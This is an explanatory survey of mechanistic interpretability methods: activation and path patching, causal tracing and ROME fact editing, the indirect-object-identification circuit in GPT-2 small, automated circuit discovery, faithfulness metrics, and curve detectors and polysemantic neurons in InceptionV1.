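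Probabilities are easier to understand than logit differences but can mislead. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Two components that add the same amount to the logit difference can therefore receive very different scores, depending on how much the rest of the network contributes.

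Probability can also hide a component that lowers it, because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John", the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of these heads lowered it by 0.022, but their detection threshold was about 0.027, so they would have missed this head. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

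The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the contrasting answer a high probability. A patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit, which raises the difference as if the patch had restored the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately and calculating several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model.

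### The direction of the patch

Zhang and Nanda only copied clean activations into corrupted runs, a method called denoising. This tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that these tests can give different results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output.

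| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

Researchers who patch in only one direction could miss A in one of these networks. The second network has a redundant component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that restoring such a component and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions.

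In denoising, restoring a late component may restore the answer even though earlier components did most of the computation, because the late component's clean activation already reflects the clean outputs of the earlier components it depends on.

In some experiments neither prompt is naturally the "clean" one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes patching in the openly available model Qwen3-4B, using 160 pairs of prompts in which one prompt elicits a short-term preference and the other a long-term one. The researchers patched from short to long and from long to short separately, because they could not assume that the model represents the two preferences symmetrically.

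### Tracing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to investigate where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives that answer, and then restore the original activations at one layer and word position at a time.

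They measure effects as differences in the probability of the correct answer:

Total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

Indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state of the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. This effect in the middle layers was the new finding. States in the last layers, just before the answer, also had strong effects, as expected, because the model has nearly finished computing the answer there.

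Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the subject, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. When they repeated the tracing with the MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so the effect of these layers must pass through the later MLPs. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

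The evidence for such a narrow location is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on several of the choices above:

- Under noise, patching the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject gives a clear peak around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda found that this peak largely disappears when they swap the subject for another landmark. Depending on the number of layers restored, it was two to five times as high with noise.
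- Measured by probability after a word swap, the effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, they were only 1.22 times as large.
- Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda patched the layers singly and added up the effects, and got a much lower peak. With five layers, the joint peak was 1.75 times the sum.

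Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

### Editing facts where tracing does not point

Meng and colleagues also tested their conclusion by changing the weights. If the middle MLPs store facts, it should be possible to write a new one there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k\* consists of the neuron activations at the last token of the subject. The value v\* is an MLP output that would make the model give the new answer, for example "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME replaces W with

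W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys found in ordinary text and Λ is a multiple of v\* − Wk\*. The formula makes W_new k\* equal to v\* while disturbing other stored values as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, although ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 99.6%.

A successful edit would support the tracing result more strongly if edits failed elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For many of these, causal tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. They used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by

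(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

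ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing may have had little left to predict. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the model to recall them from a noisy prompt, with several editing methods. The choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation in these wider tests, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in the noisy-prompt task, which closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

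Part of this is unsurprising, since Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. But the edits Hase and colleagues made also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates over many others. Tracing identifies where information is present as the model processes a prompt, but the best place to change the answer may be somewhere else. They do not reject causal tracing altogether, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

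Later work supports caution about using tracing to choose a layer:

- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the answer "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". A third wording gave layer 20. These are only a few prompts, but a method that edits one layer would have to choose between them.
- *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) finds that editing methods based on causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts. Its own method, which selects individual neurons, does this less, at some cost to the fluency of the text.
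- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, editing worked over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33.

The result for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares overall patterns across layers, while they asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. It means that tracing and editing can point to the same layers in some models, and researchers have to test this for each model.

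### What a measured effect establishes

In this line of work, a component matters if intervening on it measurably changes the output. A claim that a component matters should specify how the input was changed, how the output was measured and which population of prompts was used. For example, when "she" is changed to "he" in the filtered Winobias sentences, 10 attention heads in GPT2-small have as large an indirect effect on the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities as all 144 heads together. Other heads might matter for a different input change, output measure or set of sentences.

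Even a precise, repeatable measurement of a component's effect doesn't show what the component computes. Vig and colleagues examined the three heads with the largest effects. In their example, one head attends from the pronoun mostly to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person. These patterns show where each head gets its information. Researchers would still need to find out what each head extracts from those words and how later layers use it to make "was caring" more likely than "was screaming".

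## Tracing a whole circuit in a language model

A ranking of important heads doesn't show which heads pass information to which, so researchers also have to measure the connections between heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The name-copying heads in the previous section come from their work.

### The task

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. They call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit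 was 3.56 higher on average.

A person could solve the task in three steps:

1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
2. Cross out any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does much the same, and that 26 of its 144 attention heads do most of the work.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it. If the model's answer changes, the head may have affected the logits directly, or a later head may have used its output. Path patching separates these cases by changing the output for only one chosen receiver.

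The contrasting sentence keeps the template but has three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no correct answer. To measure how head A directly affects head B, Wang and colleagues:

1. run the model on both sentences and save all activations;
2. run the original sentence again with A's output from the contrasting sentence, while they hold every other head at its original output and let the MLPs recompute;
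3. save the query, key or value that B would compute in this run;
4. run the original sentence once more, give B the saved query, key or value, let everything after B recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Since the other heads are frozen in step 2, A's changed output cannot reach B through a third head. The receiver can also be the final state of the residual stream, which determines the logits. Wang and colleagues started there and worked backwards.

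### Working back from the answer

**Name mover heads.** Three heads, labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero), had a large positive effect on the logits. At the last word, they attend mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of single names through each head's weight matrices and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

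Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name mover heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the training penalty for wrong predictions.

**S-inhibition heads.** Wang and colleagues looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary" and away from "John". Path patching to the name movers' queries pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from the last word to the second "John". Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the heads normally suppress attention to the subject (the S in their name).

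They could do this by passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, for example with the two names in swapped positions. The results roughly follow

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if its signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and "name" is 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. Inverting only the position should give −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher probability. The heads use both signals, and position has the larger effect.

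**Duplicate token and induction heads.** The position signal comes from earlier layers. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They depend on previous token heads, which record the preceding token at each position. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads' output instead indicates that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this signal.

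When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. The researchers suspect that dropout during training made the model robust to missing parts, but they have not shown this.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
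| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", where the first one is |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

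If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so in 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

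### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it. They replace each of those heads' outputs with its average over sentences that contain three different names. This mean ablation removes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference.

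**Faithfulness** requires the circuit's performance, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** is meant to catch spare parts. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, and either one is enough. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other copy. Completeness therefore requires

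|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every set K of components in the circuit, where ∖K means "without K".

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. They then searched for bad cases by repeatedly adding to K the head that made the difference largest. This produced differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing.

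**Minimality** requires every component v to matter. For each v there must be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is necessary because other heads may compensate for v. For example, once the other three S-inhibition heads are gone, removing 7.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head passed a low bar of 1% of the model's logit difference. For two of the backup heads, the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

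Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But random and class-by-class knockouts showed that it was less complete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the worse account.

### Searching automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the patching. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge is the contribution of one component's output to another's input. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

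1. The researcher chooses a set of prompts, a set of contrasting prompts and a threshold τ.
2. ACDC starts with the complete graph, at the output.
3. For each edge into the current node, it replaces the edge's activation with the one from the contrasting prompt.
4. If the model's predictions barely change, it removes the edge permanently.
5. It moves to the next earlier node and repeats this until it reaches the input.

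To measure the change, Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC removes an edge e when

D(M, H without e) − D(M, H) < τ

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in the model. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

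ACDC also made systematic errors. It searches for edges that help the score, so it tends to miss components that work against the answer. On the IOI task, it did not recover the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, and it recovered them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds. The results also depended on the choice of contrasting prompts and, in one case, on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

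The main cost is the number of tests. Each edge needs its own run of the model over the prompts, which means tens of thousands of runs even for GPT-2 small. *Attribution patching* replaces these with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of an edge as

(e_contrast − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation on the edge and L is the measure of success, such as the logit difference. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which L changes with e on the original prompt. The model has to run once on each prompt, and a single backward pass then gives the gradients for all edges. *Edge attribution patching* ranks the edges by the size of this estimate and keeps the top ones.

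The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate all the way.

Example:

Suppose L is the square root of an activation that is 1 on the original prompt and 9 on the contrasting one. Patching would raise L from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. The gradient at 1 is 0.5, so the estimate is (9 − 1) × 0.5 = 4, twice the true effect.

Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates correlated only weakly with the actual effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. Even so, edge attribution patching matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough ranking may be enough to separate the important edges from the rest. Syed and colleagues suggest using edge attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain.

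The method does not work with KL divergence, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, which makes every gradient zero.

The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a refinement by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which requires more passes. In the square-root example, the average gradient between 1 and 9 is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change of 8 gives the correct effect of 2.

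Agreement with a manually traced circuit is an imperfect test of these methods. Conmy and colleagues caution that the manual circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and leave out some important ones.

### Sensitivity to the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored the IOI circuit with different methods. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads at certain words, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose from around 87% to well over 100%, meaning the circuit produced a larger logit difference than the full model. Scores fell when they replaced ablated activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every word position. Some combinations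 gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

The score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a recovery of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit.

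The scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task, so they do not treat this as simple measurement error. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. Setting this edge to zero destroys that information, so by this test the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with the one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so by that test the edge does not belong.

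Conmy and colleagues had searched for the circuit by swapping activations but compared the results with the correct circuit for zeroing them. This made ACDC and two other methods look worse than they were. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuit for swapping and let all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same choice arises for IOI. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas with mean ablation it only has to include what selects the right name.

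### Statistical tests and a shared benchmark

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
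- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the last two, and the IOI circuit failed all three.

The IOI circuit did much better on an easier test, which compares a circuit with randomly drawn ones. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that such circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

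They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than edges and could choose a favourable set K for each head.

To compare search methods, researchers need to test them on the same tasks and score them the same way. Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose in *MIB* (2025). On its circuit tasks, the best results came from attribution methods and from mask optimisation, which uses training to learn which parts of the model can be switched off. A public competition based on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored methods by the area under their faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes, so that results did not depend on a single size. Combining several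 methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Larger models

By 2026, researchers were running these searches on models with more than 20 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to study how models represent the distinction between living and non-living things. The models include Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, the procedure increases the number of edges in the circuit until its faithfulness is at least 85%.

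A score of 85% is then a condition for stopping, so it isn't a separate finding. The informative results would be the circuit's size and whether it also works on other kinds of prompts.

Circuits do not always carry over to other prompts, even in GPT-2. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an IOI circuit that was found on sentences with two people and contains 5% of the model's edges. Its faithfulness score was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

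### What a faithful circuit leaves open

By the usual standard in this line of work, a circuit is a small subgraph that reproduces the behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model. A score for how well it does so is meaningful only alongside the prompts, the measure of success and the ablation, including which components were left running. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that achieve 87% of the model's performance, but they measured this by ablating other heads and leaving all the MLPs in place. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model's logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the 87% depends on MLPs that the explanation does not cover.

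A higher faithfulness score does not guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits that ACDC, edge attribution patching and two other methods found from different random starting points. Even when two circuits were the same size and came from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse in a separate behavioural comparison. How often this happened depended on the ablation.

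A circuit's score, like the effect of a single component, does not explain what the parts compute. In the IOI study, identifying the heads' roles required additional analysis of their attention patterns and weights.

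## Reading features and circuits from the weights

Olah and colleagues studied what individual neurons compute in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014. They tried to read from the weights how each neuron works.

They make three claims, which they describe as speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a direction in activation space, and often to a single neuron.
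2. The weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can understand these circuits in detail.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some believed that image networks rely mainly on texture, in which case a neuron that seems to detect dogs might respond to fur instead. Olah and colleagues therefore focused mainly on a modest case, neurons that detect curves. Researchers already agreed that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complicated and easy to draw.

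### What makes a curve detector fire

InceptionV1 applies each neuron to many overlapping patches of an image and gets one activation per patch. Its mixed3b layer has ten neurons that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines the first four arguments more closely, often using a single neuron, 3b:379.

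Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of an image, step by step, to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve detectors, the result is always a curve, even when the procedure also rewards images that differ from each other. Everything in the final image is there because it excited the neuron, so the curves are evidence of what causes the neuron to fire. If something else excited it equally strongly, the varied images should have included it. But the method only finds what excites a neuron most, and the neuron could respond to other things when it fires at ordinary strengths.

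Dataset examples can reveal this. Researchers run the network on ordinary photographs and look at the ones that excite the neuron to different degrees. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation. His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came from curves in the right orientation, weaker ones from flatter or slightly rotated curves, and strongly negative values from curves turned more than 45° away. (The network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on.)

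The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually very weakly. Most weak activations come from images that Cammarata did not label as curves. To take strength into account, he and his colleagues calculated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation.

Example:

Suppose a neuron fires 110 times. Its activation is 1 in the 100 cases without a curve and 12 in the 10 cases with one. Curves then account for only 9% of the firings but about 55% of the total activation (120 of 220).

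For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together also contributed 55%. The remaining 45% is a large share for a neuron thought to have no second function. Cammarata and colleagues explain it as labelling errors and noise. They checked many of the images with attribution, which multiplies each activation in the previous layer by its weight to find out what excited the neuron, and found faint curves missing from the labels. Many of the strongest examples are photographs of clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector, but attribution showed that the curves in these images excited it.

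Synthetic examples are images that researchers draw themselves, so they can change one property at a time. Some simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, which shows that the neurons don't need a whole object such as a clock or wheel. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles, to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated the neurons less than curves did, and the response rose gradually as the corner became rounder. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are not very reliable curve detectors.

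Joint tuning tests whether the ten neurons detect the same thing in different orientations. When researchers rotate an image that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts firing. If each neuron detected a different kind of object, rotating the image would not systematically excite another neuron.

The ten neurons leave some gaps between their orientations. Other neurons, which each respond to two orientations, help fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors in these gaps, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network used to look for features beyond the individual neurons. This supports the view that some features are directions that don't correspond to any single neuron.

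### Reading the weights between two neurons

The other three arguments concern how the network builds and uses its curve detectors.

A curve detector in mixed3b looks at a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the previous layer. It has 25 weights for each earlier neuron, one per position, and computes

s = b + Σᵢ Σₚ wᵢ(p) aᵢ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of earlier neuron i at position p, wᵢ(p) is the weight on it, and b is a constant.

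The weights are hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier neurons detect. Several of these neurons are simpler curve detectors. When an earlier detector has the same orientation as the later one, the large positive weights form an arc across the grid, surrounded by small or negative weights. The later neuron thus responds to short pieces of curve at every point along a longer one. When the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

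Example:

Suppose the arc covers five positions, with a weight at each of 2 for the earlier detector of the same orientation and −2 for the opposite one. A full curve that activates the first detector at 3 in all five positions adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 to s. A fragment that activates it at 3 in only one position adds 6. A curve that bends the other way and activates the opposite detector just as strongly subtracts 30.

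This is the implementation argument. The explanation would have been doubtful if the weights had formed no recognisable pattern, or if the largest had come from neurons unrelated to lines and curves. The pattern also rotates with the orientation of the detector, as it should if all ten neurons use the same method. But Olah and colleagues mention two gaps. They don't understand the role of many smaller weights. The network also computes this connection in two steps, which they multiply together, ignoring a nonlinear function in between.

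The argument from downstream use is that curve detectors feed into neurons in the next layer for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if they detect curves. Downstream use matters because a neuron could respond to curves perfectly and still have no influence on the rest of the network, like the unused units in Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network. The label "curve detector" would also be misleading if later neurons used these neurons mostly for something unrelated to curves.

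For the last argument, the researchers set the weights of a small replacement network by hand, using only their account of how curve detection works. If the account had left out something essential, the replacement should have failed. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-set neurons respond much like the learned ones to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The described method is therefore sufficient to produce roughly the same responses, though other methods might produce them too.

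Olah and colleagues concede that the seven arguments together do not rule out a second trigger, though it would have to be rare or have only a weak effect.

The same tests can show that a plausible label is inaccurate. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and a smooth area on the other. "High-low frequency detector" is a more accurate name for them than "boundary detector". The pattern often occurs at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes cases where these neurons fire without any object boundary, for example at the text of a watermark.

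Larger circuits work in a similar way. One circuit for recognising dog heads spans four layers and has separate pathways for heads that face left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to detect a head facing either way. The weights suggest that the network checks how the parts are arranged, because units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. A simpler method would have been to look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

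Language models are harder to read from their weights because what an attention head passes on depends on the text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses a simple weighted sum to approximate what some heads in GPT-2 small pass on, which works because these heads attend to words mainly according to their position. The method needs a sample text to estimate typical values, but it can then find neurons from the weights, including one in the first layer that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

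### Do different networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues call their evidence for universality anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different architectures. A few simple features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the usual ImageNet.

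*Curve Detectors* reports that curve-detecting neurons in many models, including some trained on Places365, also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. This shared quirk is better evidence of a shared mechanism than curve detection itself, which is useful enough that different networks might learn it in different ways. But the quirk could also come from the training images, since clocks and wheels have such lines too.

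Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues don't consider this enough to show that the networks learned the same features, because a fur detector in one network would correlate with a dog detector in another. A better test, which they had not yet done, would first establish what the neurons detect in each network and then check whether similar weights connect them.

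If universality holds, researchers could compile a catalogue of features and look for them in each new model. Otherwise, they would have to start again with every important model. The Clock and Pizza networks are evidence against the strongest form of universality.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons do not seem to have a single meaning. The best-known example is 4e:55, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

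"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of the neuron produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the paper rejects the idea that it detects some subtle feature they all share.

Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

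A circuit for detecting cars suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In a layer called mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by looking for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equivalent neuron. Instead, the car neuron connects to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network had already isolated the car feature, Olah and colleagues concluded that spreading it over neurons that detect other things was not accidental. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons.

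Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. If activations can be negative, the concepts can sit at equal angles (0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°) in the plane of the two activations. A later neuron detects a concept by measuring how far the activations point in that concept's direction.

If only the concept at 0° is present, with a strength of 1, the measurement is 1 for that concept. It is cos 72°, or about 0.31, for its two neighbours and negative for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. But if the concepts at 0° and 144° occur together, each measures only 0.19, and the network would miss both. It would instead detect the concept at 72°, which is absent but measures 0.62.

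Superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Interference is also less of a problem in layers with many neurons, which have room for a huge number of directions at almost right angles to each other. If networks do use superposition, a neuron's different meanings need not be related, and researchers have to separate the features before they can read the circuits.

### Cammarata's reassessment

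Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected this explanation in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and his colleagues had misread both the cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

He says that 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, round shapes inhibit the neuron, and the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

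The pool tables are the most useful evidence, because they have neither whiskers nor headlights. The dobermann also helps, since a neuron for animal faces in general should respond to it. But the 2020 visualisations are some evidence against a detector for V shapes alone, which would not need the fur, whiskers and shiny metal they contained. A full account would also have to explain the cat legs. Drawing plain V shapes at different angles and widths, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves, would show how much of the response comes from the shape.

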